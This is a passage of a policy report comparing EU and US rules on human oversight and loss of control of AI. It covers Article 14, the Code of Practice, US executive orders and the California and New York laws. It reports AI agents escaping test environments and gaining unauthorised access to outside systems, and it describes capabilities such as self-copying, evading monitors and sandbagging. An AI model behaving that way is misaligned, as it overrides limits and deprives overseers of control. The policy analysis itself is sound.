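No employer has to do any of this yet. The duties for Annex III systems, which National Law Review notes include AI used in employment, were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments known as the "digital omnibus" came into force a week earlier and postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay: the technical standards that providers need were late, and so were the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance. The main dates are now as follows.

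| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Most of the Act's bans on particular uses of AI |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
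| December 2, 2027 | Article 14 and related duties for Annex III systems, such as the one that ranks applicants |
| August 2, 2028 | The same duties for AI in products under Annex I |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. If the retailer installs its ranking software in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after December 2. Companies update software often, so how much the exemption covers depends on which updates count as significant. The exemption also gives providers a reason to sell before the deadline.

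The amendments weakened one duty that supports oversight. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", the knowledge to use AI sensibly, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, which providers can use while the European standards are delayed.

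The new ban in December 2026 is closer to what this report calls state control of AI services, because it limits what a service may produce. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended for such material, or if the system foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Chinese regulators also prohibit sexual and illegal content, but the AI Act has no counterpart to the Chinese duty to uphold "core socialist values".

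### Do human overseers catch the errors?

Article 14 rests on the assumption that a competent person will notice when an AI system is wrong. Several experiments suggest that people often don't.

Even radiologists with many years of practice, who have more training than a recruiter is likely to get, can be misled by wrong suggestions they believe come from an AI. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, and the researchers had made 12 of these suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

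The closest test of Article 14 comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some worked with an AI designed to be fair and others with a generic one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, although they were still affected by the participants' own prejudices.

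In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers showed a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation. This problem differs from automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. A radiologist who accepts a wrong rating would presumably want to know about it, but a recruiter who shares the software's preference for men may see nothing to correct. Teaching that recruiter about automation bias won't change this.

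More accurate software could even make oversight harder. A recruiter who has seen 200 sensible rankings in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely, so an error may be more likely to go unnoticed in an accurate system than in one that makes errors often.

Supporters of the oversight duty can reasonably reply that it was never meant to be a catchall. Specialists quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, made this point and said that oversight works only if the overseer has enough literacy, training and authority. The Act requires other safeguards, including risk management and checks on training data and accuracy, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain. The Joint Research Centre's results partly support this view, since using a fairer AI did reduce bias. Supporters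 can also point out that an experiment doesn't reproduce the months of practice with one system that a good employer would provide.

The reply is a better defence of the Act as a whole than of Article 14. If most of the protection comes from data checks and testing, the overseer adds little unless someone measures what she catches. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that regulators could use a checklist, which takes little effort but may miss ineffective oversight, or test real overseers, which takes time and has to fit each workplace. An employer could plant a few deliberately bad rankings each month and count how many the recruiter corrects. Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test. Without one, an inspector can confirm that there is a stop button and a training certificate, but not that anyone would use the button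 in time.

### Loss of control as a systemic risk

Under the Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities are high enough for harm to spread widely through the EU market. Those capabilities are difficult to measure directly, so the Act also considers the amount of computation used in training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations to train it. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. The threshold is 100 times the amount that helps identify a model as general-purpose.

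Training computation correlates with ability, but it doesn't show whether a model can deceive its testers, and better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computation. To account for this, Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

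Article 55 requires the developer of a model in this class to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. These duties cover open-source models too, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms, although releasing a smaller model under an open licence can exempt its developer from some other duties.

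That list does not mention loss of control by name. The connection comes from Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, which refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own, so the binding EU law on AI escaping human control is a general duty to reduce systemic risk, interpreted in light of this recital.

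The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Independent experts wrote the Code for the Commission, and it appeared in July 2025. It is voluntary, but every developer using its safety chapter must examine four risks, which are loss of control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

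Unlike version 2.0 of the Chinese framework, the Code separates loss of control from the spread of weapons knowledge. Samwald and colleagues also specify that it is humans who lose control, but not which humans. A developer that could still shut down a model would keep control in this sense, even if its customers and the Commission could not shut it down.

The Code distinguishes what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). Capabilities relevant to control include working autonomously, planning over long periods, recognising when it is being tested, evading oversight and copying itself. Propensities include misalignment with human intent, seeking power, colluding with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person would have in the same situation. The distinction is useful because capabilities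 and propensities require different tests. A tester can find out whether a model is able to copy itself to another server by instructing it to, but to find out whether it tends to, she has to give it the opportunity and see whether it does so uninstructed.

A third factor is the model's surroundings, including its access to tools and the level of human oversight. This factor connects the Act's two ideas of control, because an inattentive operator makes loss of control more likely. The evidence about recruiters and radiologists is therefore also relevant to frontier models.

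### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

The Code requires developers to divide each of the four main risks into tiers, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The developer then explains which tiers it considers acceptable, and with which safeguards.

The Code does not supply tiers for loss of control, but a developer might define three. In the lowest tier, the model fails to copy itself even when testers give it passwords and instructions. In the middle tier, it succeeds with that help. In the highest, it finds the passwords itself and hides the copy. The developer could decide to accept a model in the middle tier if staff monitor its actions and it has no access to its own files, but never to release a model in the highest tier.

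Next, the developer tests the model, writes out scenarios for how harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. Tests can miss abilities, so the methods have to minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately performing badly ("sandbagging"). The decision must also leave a safety margin for flawed tests, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that fail. If the model scores just below the highest tier, a developer that takes the margin seriously would treat it as having reached that tier.

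If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment and, where necessary, withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Code applies this rule to development and use as well as sale, so it covers models that a company runs only internally, which China's Interim Measures exempt.

Outside experts normally have to test the model too. A developer can do without them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Before putting the model on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. Unlike China's filing system for chatbots, the Code doesn't make the developer wait for approval.

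Critics say that this leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that neither the AI Act nor the other main frameworks, including the Council of Europe's AI convention, define acceptable risk in numbers. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They want a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate for an AI system and the conditions in which it applies. Statistical tests would then estimate an upper limit for the system's real failure rate, without access to its internal workings.

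This approach fits loss of control badly, though it could work well for their example, a car's automatic brakes. Their method measures how often random changes to an input cause an error, and it assumes that the system isn't an adversary. A model that recognises a test and behaves well until release could get an excellent score. Also, nobody has observed enough cases of serious loss of control to calculate a rate per billion hours. The criticism still has force, because under the Code two developers could get the same test results and reach opposite decisions, each with a written justification. A regulator can set the tiers without a failure rate, but the Code leaves that to the developers too.

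### Who signed the Code

The Code is one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and companies that don't sign it have to demonstrate compliance by other means. Signing was attractive partly because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

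Most of the big American developers signed the Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) reported that the first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on loss of control, and had criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach".

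Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta may have a point about the level of detail, since Article 55 is short and the Code's safety chapter is about 40 pages long. But refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from Article 55.

TechInformed reported that no Chinese company was among the first signatories of the Code, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were still missing from the Commission's list in September 2026. No Chinese developer has therefore committed to the Code's definition of loss of control, the most detailed in EU policy. The Act still applies to these companies if they offer their models in the EU. They may object to the Code's idea of control, but companies can also stay out for other reasons, such as the cost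 of the paperwork or reluctance to give a foreign regulator details of their models.

Chinese models nevertheless affect how the Code works. A signatory doesn't have to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so each stronger release from DeepSeek or Moonshot could exempt some European or American models from the security rules. This exemption makes sense as far as theft goes, since a thief gains little from stealing the weaker model.

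### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For the year before that, the duties applied but the Commission could not penalise developers.

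The digital omnibus also widened the AI Office's role. If one corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a product based on it, the AI Office now generally supervises the product too. For example, if OpenAI sold its own recruitment software, the AI Office would be responsible for both kinds of control. If a small German company built the same software on OpenAI's model, a German authority would check the human oversight and the AI Office would check the model.

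The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. More than 30 developers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Companies that give misleading answers risk a fine. The office also opened a complaints tool and a channel for whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help test models.

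Two incidents in the summer made the safety questions urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for developers to "get their advanced models under control". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

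In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," Virkkunen said. Her statement combines the language of both parts of the Act, much as Xi's speeches combine several meanings of *kekong*. The requests, however, concerned models and did not involve Article 14.

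It is uncertain whether the Act covers what happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute that it does. One reason for doubt is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Code, which both companies signed, covers the whole life of a model, including development. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it interprets, and if a court took the exclusion literally, the Commission would have no power over a dangerous model until its developer put it on the market.

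The steps reported up to early December 2026 were requests for information, not fines or recalls. A recall would also require the model to be on sale in Europe, and in September the Commission declined to say which versions were on sale there.

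## United States: federal policy on advanced AI and the state laws of California and New York

No federal law requires American AI developers to keep control of their models. Presidents have instead relied on executive orders, contracts and voluntary agreements. In 2023, the White House worried that a model might deceive the people in charge of it, but in 2026 it worried more about hackers, China, and vendors who could switch off a system that American soldiers rely on. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to plan for the risk that a model escapes their control. These laws apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and some of the best models of 2026 may fall below that threshold.

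### Evasion of control in the 2023 order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It created the category "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that is good at tasks which seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks, which NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, later quoted in a report on openly released models. A model could help amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities for powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

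The last example is a loss of technical control, which, unlike the other two, doesn't require a person who intends harm. A model fell into the category even if its developer had added safeguards, so the definition depended on what the model could do. In the think tank CNAS's annotated copy of the order (2023), Paul Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative", though he saw early signs of them in the best models of the time. Since then, models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken out of test environments, although a model can do that without deceiving anyone.

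Biden's order used a Korean War-era law on defence production to make developers report to the government, but it gave the government no power to stop a release. Developers had to disclose their training plans, their protections against theft of the model and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criterion, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

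Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. He later described the revocation in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as ending his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". The order's placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations remained in use because state legislators had already begun to adopt it.

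### The Action Plan and CAISI

Trump's own policy, *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan, followed in July 2025. According to its first sentence, the United States is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI (reprinted with comments in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

The plan also raises a concern about control that many safety researchers share. Developers know in broad terms how their models work, but often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI where lives are at stake. The plan therefore asks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness (performing well in unexpected or hostile conditions). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, placed this call for investment "at the heart" of the plan,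 which is a generous reading because the plan gives much more space to data centres, exports and deregulation. The plan treats control as a research problem for the government to fund, and developers don't have to use the results.

The plan's section on testing is more concrete. It gives CAISI the job of evaluating the most powerful AI systems for risks to national security, in partnership with developers. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the plan's recognition that these systems may soon pose new risks of this kind, including cyberattacks.

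CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of its name and gave it a new mandate. It became the industry's main government contact for testing, under voluntary agreements. Its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control was not among the named examples, although testing a model's hacking ability gives some evidence of whether it could break out of its sandbox. CAISI was also to examine foreign AI systems for back doors and covert influence, and to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

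One of CAISI's tasks under the Action Plan is to study Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and publish the results where appropriate. Chinese regulators, by contrast, test chatbots for departures from the Party's line.

The administration also has political requirements. In July 2025, Trump signed an order that stops federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it. The order is much weaker than state control of AI services in China, because a company can still offer the public any chatbot it likes. It could still affect public chatbots, since a developer may not want to maintain separate versions for the government and the public.

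How much CAISI can learn depends on the companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in earlier agreements to give NIST, CAISI's parent agency, access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for making the results public.

### June 2026: the security agencies take over testing

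In late May 2026, Trump called off a signing ceremony for an order on the most advanced models because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. Fortune (2026) reported that he signed an order on the same subject on June 2. That order, Executive Order 14409, created a voluntary review of models before release.

Klare writes that the order authorises the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The test is a classified benchmark of a model's ability in cyber operations, not of whether its developer can control it. A model that lies to its developer might therefore not be covered if it is mediocre at hacking, even though a completely obedient model that excels at hacking would be. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift since 2023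 from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 5, is the federal text that defines "controllability". It replaced National Security Memorandum 25, from the Biden administration, and it turns the definition into work for officials. They had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, and they must give priority to research that makes systems more steerable and controllable. They also had to plan a test range for national security uses. (The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is a separate directive.)

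The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts this approach with the Biden administration's, which relied on voluntary testing at NIST, a civilian agency, and pressed for shared international norms. The security agencies now do the testing themselves, and vendors accept the standard as a term of their contracts. The standard is therefore stricter than anything CAISI can ask for, but it applies only to systems that the security agencies buy.

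The memorandum also states more clearly than most texts who should be in control. It defines the "chain of command" as the line of people through whom authority, direction and control pass, and it keeps commanders responsible for how they use AI. The developer is not in that line, which fits the memorandum's rule that vendors must not be able to switch off military systems.

That rule prevents a company from abandoning soldiers in the middle of an operation, but it could also slow down a recall. If a developer discovered that one of its models had learned to hide its actions from monitors, it could withdraw the model from commercial customers the same day but would need permission before switching off the military's copy. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer should be able to withdraw a dangerous model, whereas the American memorandum treats that ability as a threat. The two do not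 conflict in law, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The Council on Foreign Relations asks whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides if a use of AI is lawful. Legality is separate from technical control, because a commander can have perfect technical control of a surveillance system and still use it illegally.

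### "Super intelligence" and the September accord

Trump proposed a new name for AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won about 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc notes that the September 29 order cites no other consultation.

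Executive Order 14434 renames AI "super intelligence" (SI) but keeps the existing legal definition, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, so it includes spam filters. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term, and Wiley warns that federal vocabulary may diverge from the terms used in state laws and international standards.

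Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. This confusion is fairly harmless inside a government office, but less so in an international negotiation.

On September 29, the day he signed the renaming order, Trump and six technology executives also signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

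1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

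The clause on unintended hacking followed reports of such incidents from three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It commits the signatories to technical control starting in training, before a model has any customers. The outside auditor is also a useful addition. But all four layers report to the company, and the accord doesn't entitle the government to see an audit or delay a model. If the auditor finds a serious fault and the board committee accepts it, the accord gives nobody else the power to object.

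Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026), and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta signed the accord, although it had refused to sign any part of the EU's Code. This may be because the Code requires developers to justify their decisions to a regulator and the accord does not. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

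### The race with China, and Trump's changing tone

The administration sees the main danger as the possibility that the United States could lose its lead to China. The federal website SI.gov, the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, announces a race for super intelligence and adds, "We intend to win it." It says that the country with the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. The 2025 Action Plan made the same argument in nearly the same words, but used "AI" instead of "SI".

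The argument is roughly that the leading country's companies sell their chips and models to everyone else, and so decide how AI works in practice. Its armed forces also get the best systems. A rule that slows American developers does not slow Chinese ones, so it makes a Chinese lead more likely. The White House adds in NSPM-11 that America's competitors already use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". On this view, safety rules could reduce human control of AI worldwide, because less careful governments would own the most powerful systems.

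On September 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued at the UN Security Council against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. He pointed instead to American testing, coordination on cybersecurity, and law enforcement against harmful uses.

The argument has some force against a burdensome rule that only American companies would follow, but it doesn't show that every rule is burdensome. A company can publish its safety plan in an afternoon, whereas waiting six months for a licence could put it a generation of models behind. Winning the race also doesn't ensure that the winner can control its models. An American model that deceives its developer is a danger to Americans even if the best Chinese model is a year behind.

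Trump came somewhat closer to accepting this in his remarks during the autumn. On September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). On October 4, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. By early November, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

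On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). On December 4, he praised the term "super intelligence" but said that the technology "might be too super" at times, adding, "We have to be a little bit careful with that" (quoted in Giella).

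Trump went from denying the danger to conceding that someone has to manage it, but his view of who should do so hardly changed. In September he wanted companies to police themselves, and in November he still opposed strong regulation. An American diplomat could now probably agree to a sentence about the risks of losing control, which would have been awkward in mid-September, but not to a binding duty on American developers.

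### What California and New York require

California first tried to regulate technical control directly with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On September 29, 2025, he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which relies on disclosure. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

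New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts how Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes and lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's. The revised text no longer includes that prohibition.

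Both laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or "evading the control of its Frontier Developer or user". The last phrase is New York's wording, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

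The evasion clause specifies whose control the model has to evade, which the Chinese framework and the EU's Code do not. But evasion alone is not a catastrophic risk under either law. If a model copied itself to a rented server and did nothing there, a developer would still have to ask whether the copying could foreseeably lead to 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Safety researchers might find the copying itself alarming, because people could no longer be sure of switching the model off.

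California and New York also treat human oversight differently from the EU. The AI Act requires an employer to provide a competent overseer. The two state laws do not require a company to appoint one, but their definition of catastrophic risk uses oversight to determine which autonomous crimes count. A company could therefore benefit from having a token supervisor. If an employee was nominally watching while an AI agent emptied thousands of bank accounts, the company might argue that the agent had human supervision, and a court would have to decide whether that supervision was "meaningful".

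According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and risks from information that is already public. The exclusion for federal activity leaves military uses to documents such as NSPM-11.

The laws also define "critical safety incidents", which developers must report. One is "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Another occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This second definition resembles the evasion clause that Trump revoked in 2025. It doesn't require an injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic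 risk.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model | Same |
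| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does about them, when it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also address risks from the company's internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. This requirement covers systems that China's Interim Measures exempt. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks and transparency reports in the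 two states identical.

Neither law sets a limit on acceptable risk. Each company sets its own thresholds and can incur a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep the framework vague. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $300 million under the AI Act, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. Publicity may well worry the company more than fines, because a journalist or a rival can read the framework and ask why the developer ignored it. California also gives legal protection to employees who report a danger.

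### Which models reach 10^26 operations?

All of these duties depend on whether a model counts as a "frontier model". On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that outside estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high.

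If Anthropic and California count operations in the same way, most of the company's 2026 models were not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would not have had to publish transparency reports for them or report critical safety incidents involving them. It could still be a large frontier developer because of a bigger model, and would then need a framework, but the framework would have to cover only its frontier models. Anthropic can publish more than the law requires, but SB 53 was meant to end the reliance on voluntary disclosure.

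The US and EU rules may not count training computation in the same way. Biden's order referred simply to the computing power used to train a model. California's SB 53 adds together the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results) or other material modification by the developer. New York's final law conforms to California's definition. The EU's count is broader still, because a recital of the AI Act also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

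Which computation counts can determine whether a model is covered. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. By this estimate, a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. If the developer then spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. If the developer instead uses that computation to have an older model write practice problems, it is less clear whether California would count it, because the state's list doesn't mention synthetic data. The model would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 even without the additional computation.

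Kaplan's statement therefore does not settle the legal status of any particular Claude model. A model just below 10^26 operations on a narrow count of training compute could be above that threshold on California's broader count. A model at 2 × 10^25 would almost certainly stay below California's threshold but exceed the EU's, so it could be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law without being a frontier model under California law.

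Better algorithms will make the problem worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. The year after that, it would need less than 3 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

A computing threshold still has advantages. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, so it can prepare, and a model can't change the figure by deliberately performing badly on a test. A sensible law might keep the threshold and add other triggers. New York's original bill did this by also covering models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The threshold for those models was $5 million in computing costs, according to Mondaq.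 New York's final law follows California's instead.

The EU lets the Commission designate a dangerous model even if it falls below the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The federal order of June 2026 instead measures capability directly, though only in cyber operations and only with a secret test.

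### Attempts to override the state laws

The administration wants fewer state rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The Action Plan then proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. SB 53 came after the moratorium failed (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025).

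In December 2025, Trump tried again to limit state AI laws, this time with Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so he used indirect means. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most onerous, and officials to make some federal broadband funding depend on a state's AI rules. He also asked for draft legislation that would create a single national framework. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order.

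The administration's stated reason, in a June 2026 White House fact sheet, was to spare innovators an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" of varying state laws. This complaint is reasonable for state AI laws in general, which cover subjects from hiring to deepfakes, but weak for laws on frontier models, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. A developer that has prepared its California framework has already done most of the work needed to comply with New York's law.

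### Who could stop a release under the proposals in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

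| Proposal | Sponsor or status | How the government could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, revised version | Could block a dangerous model, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
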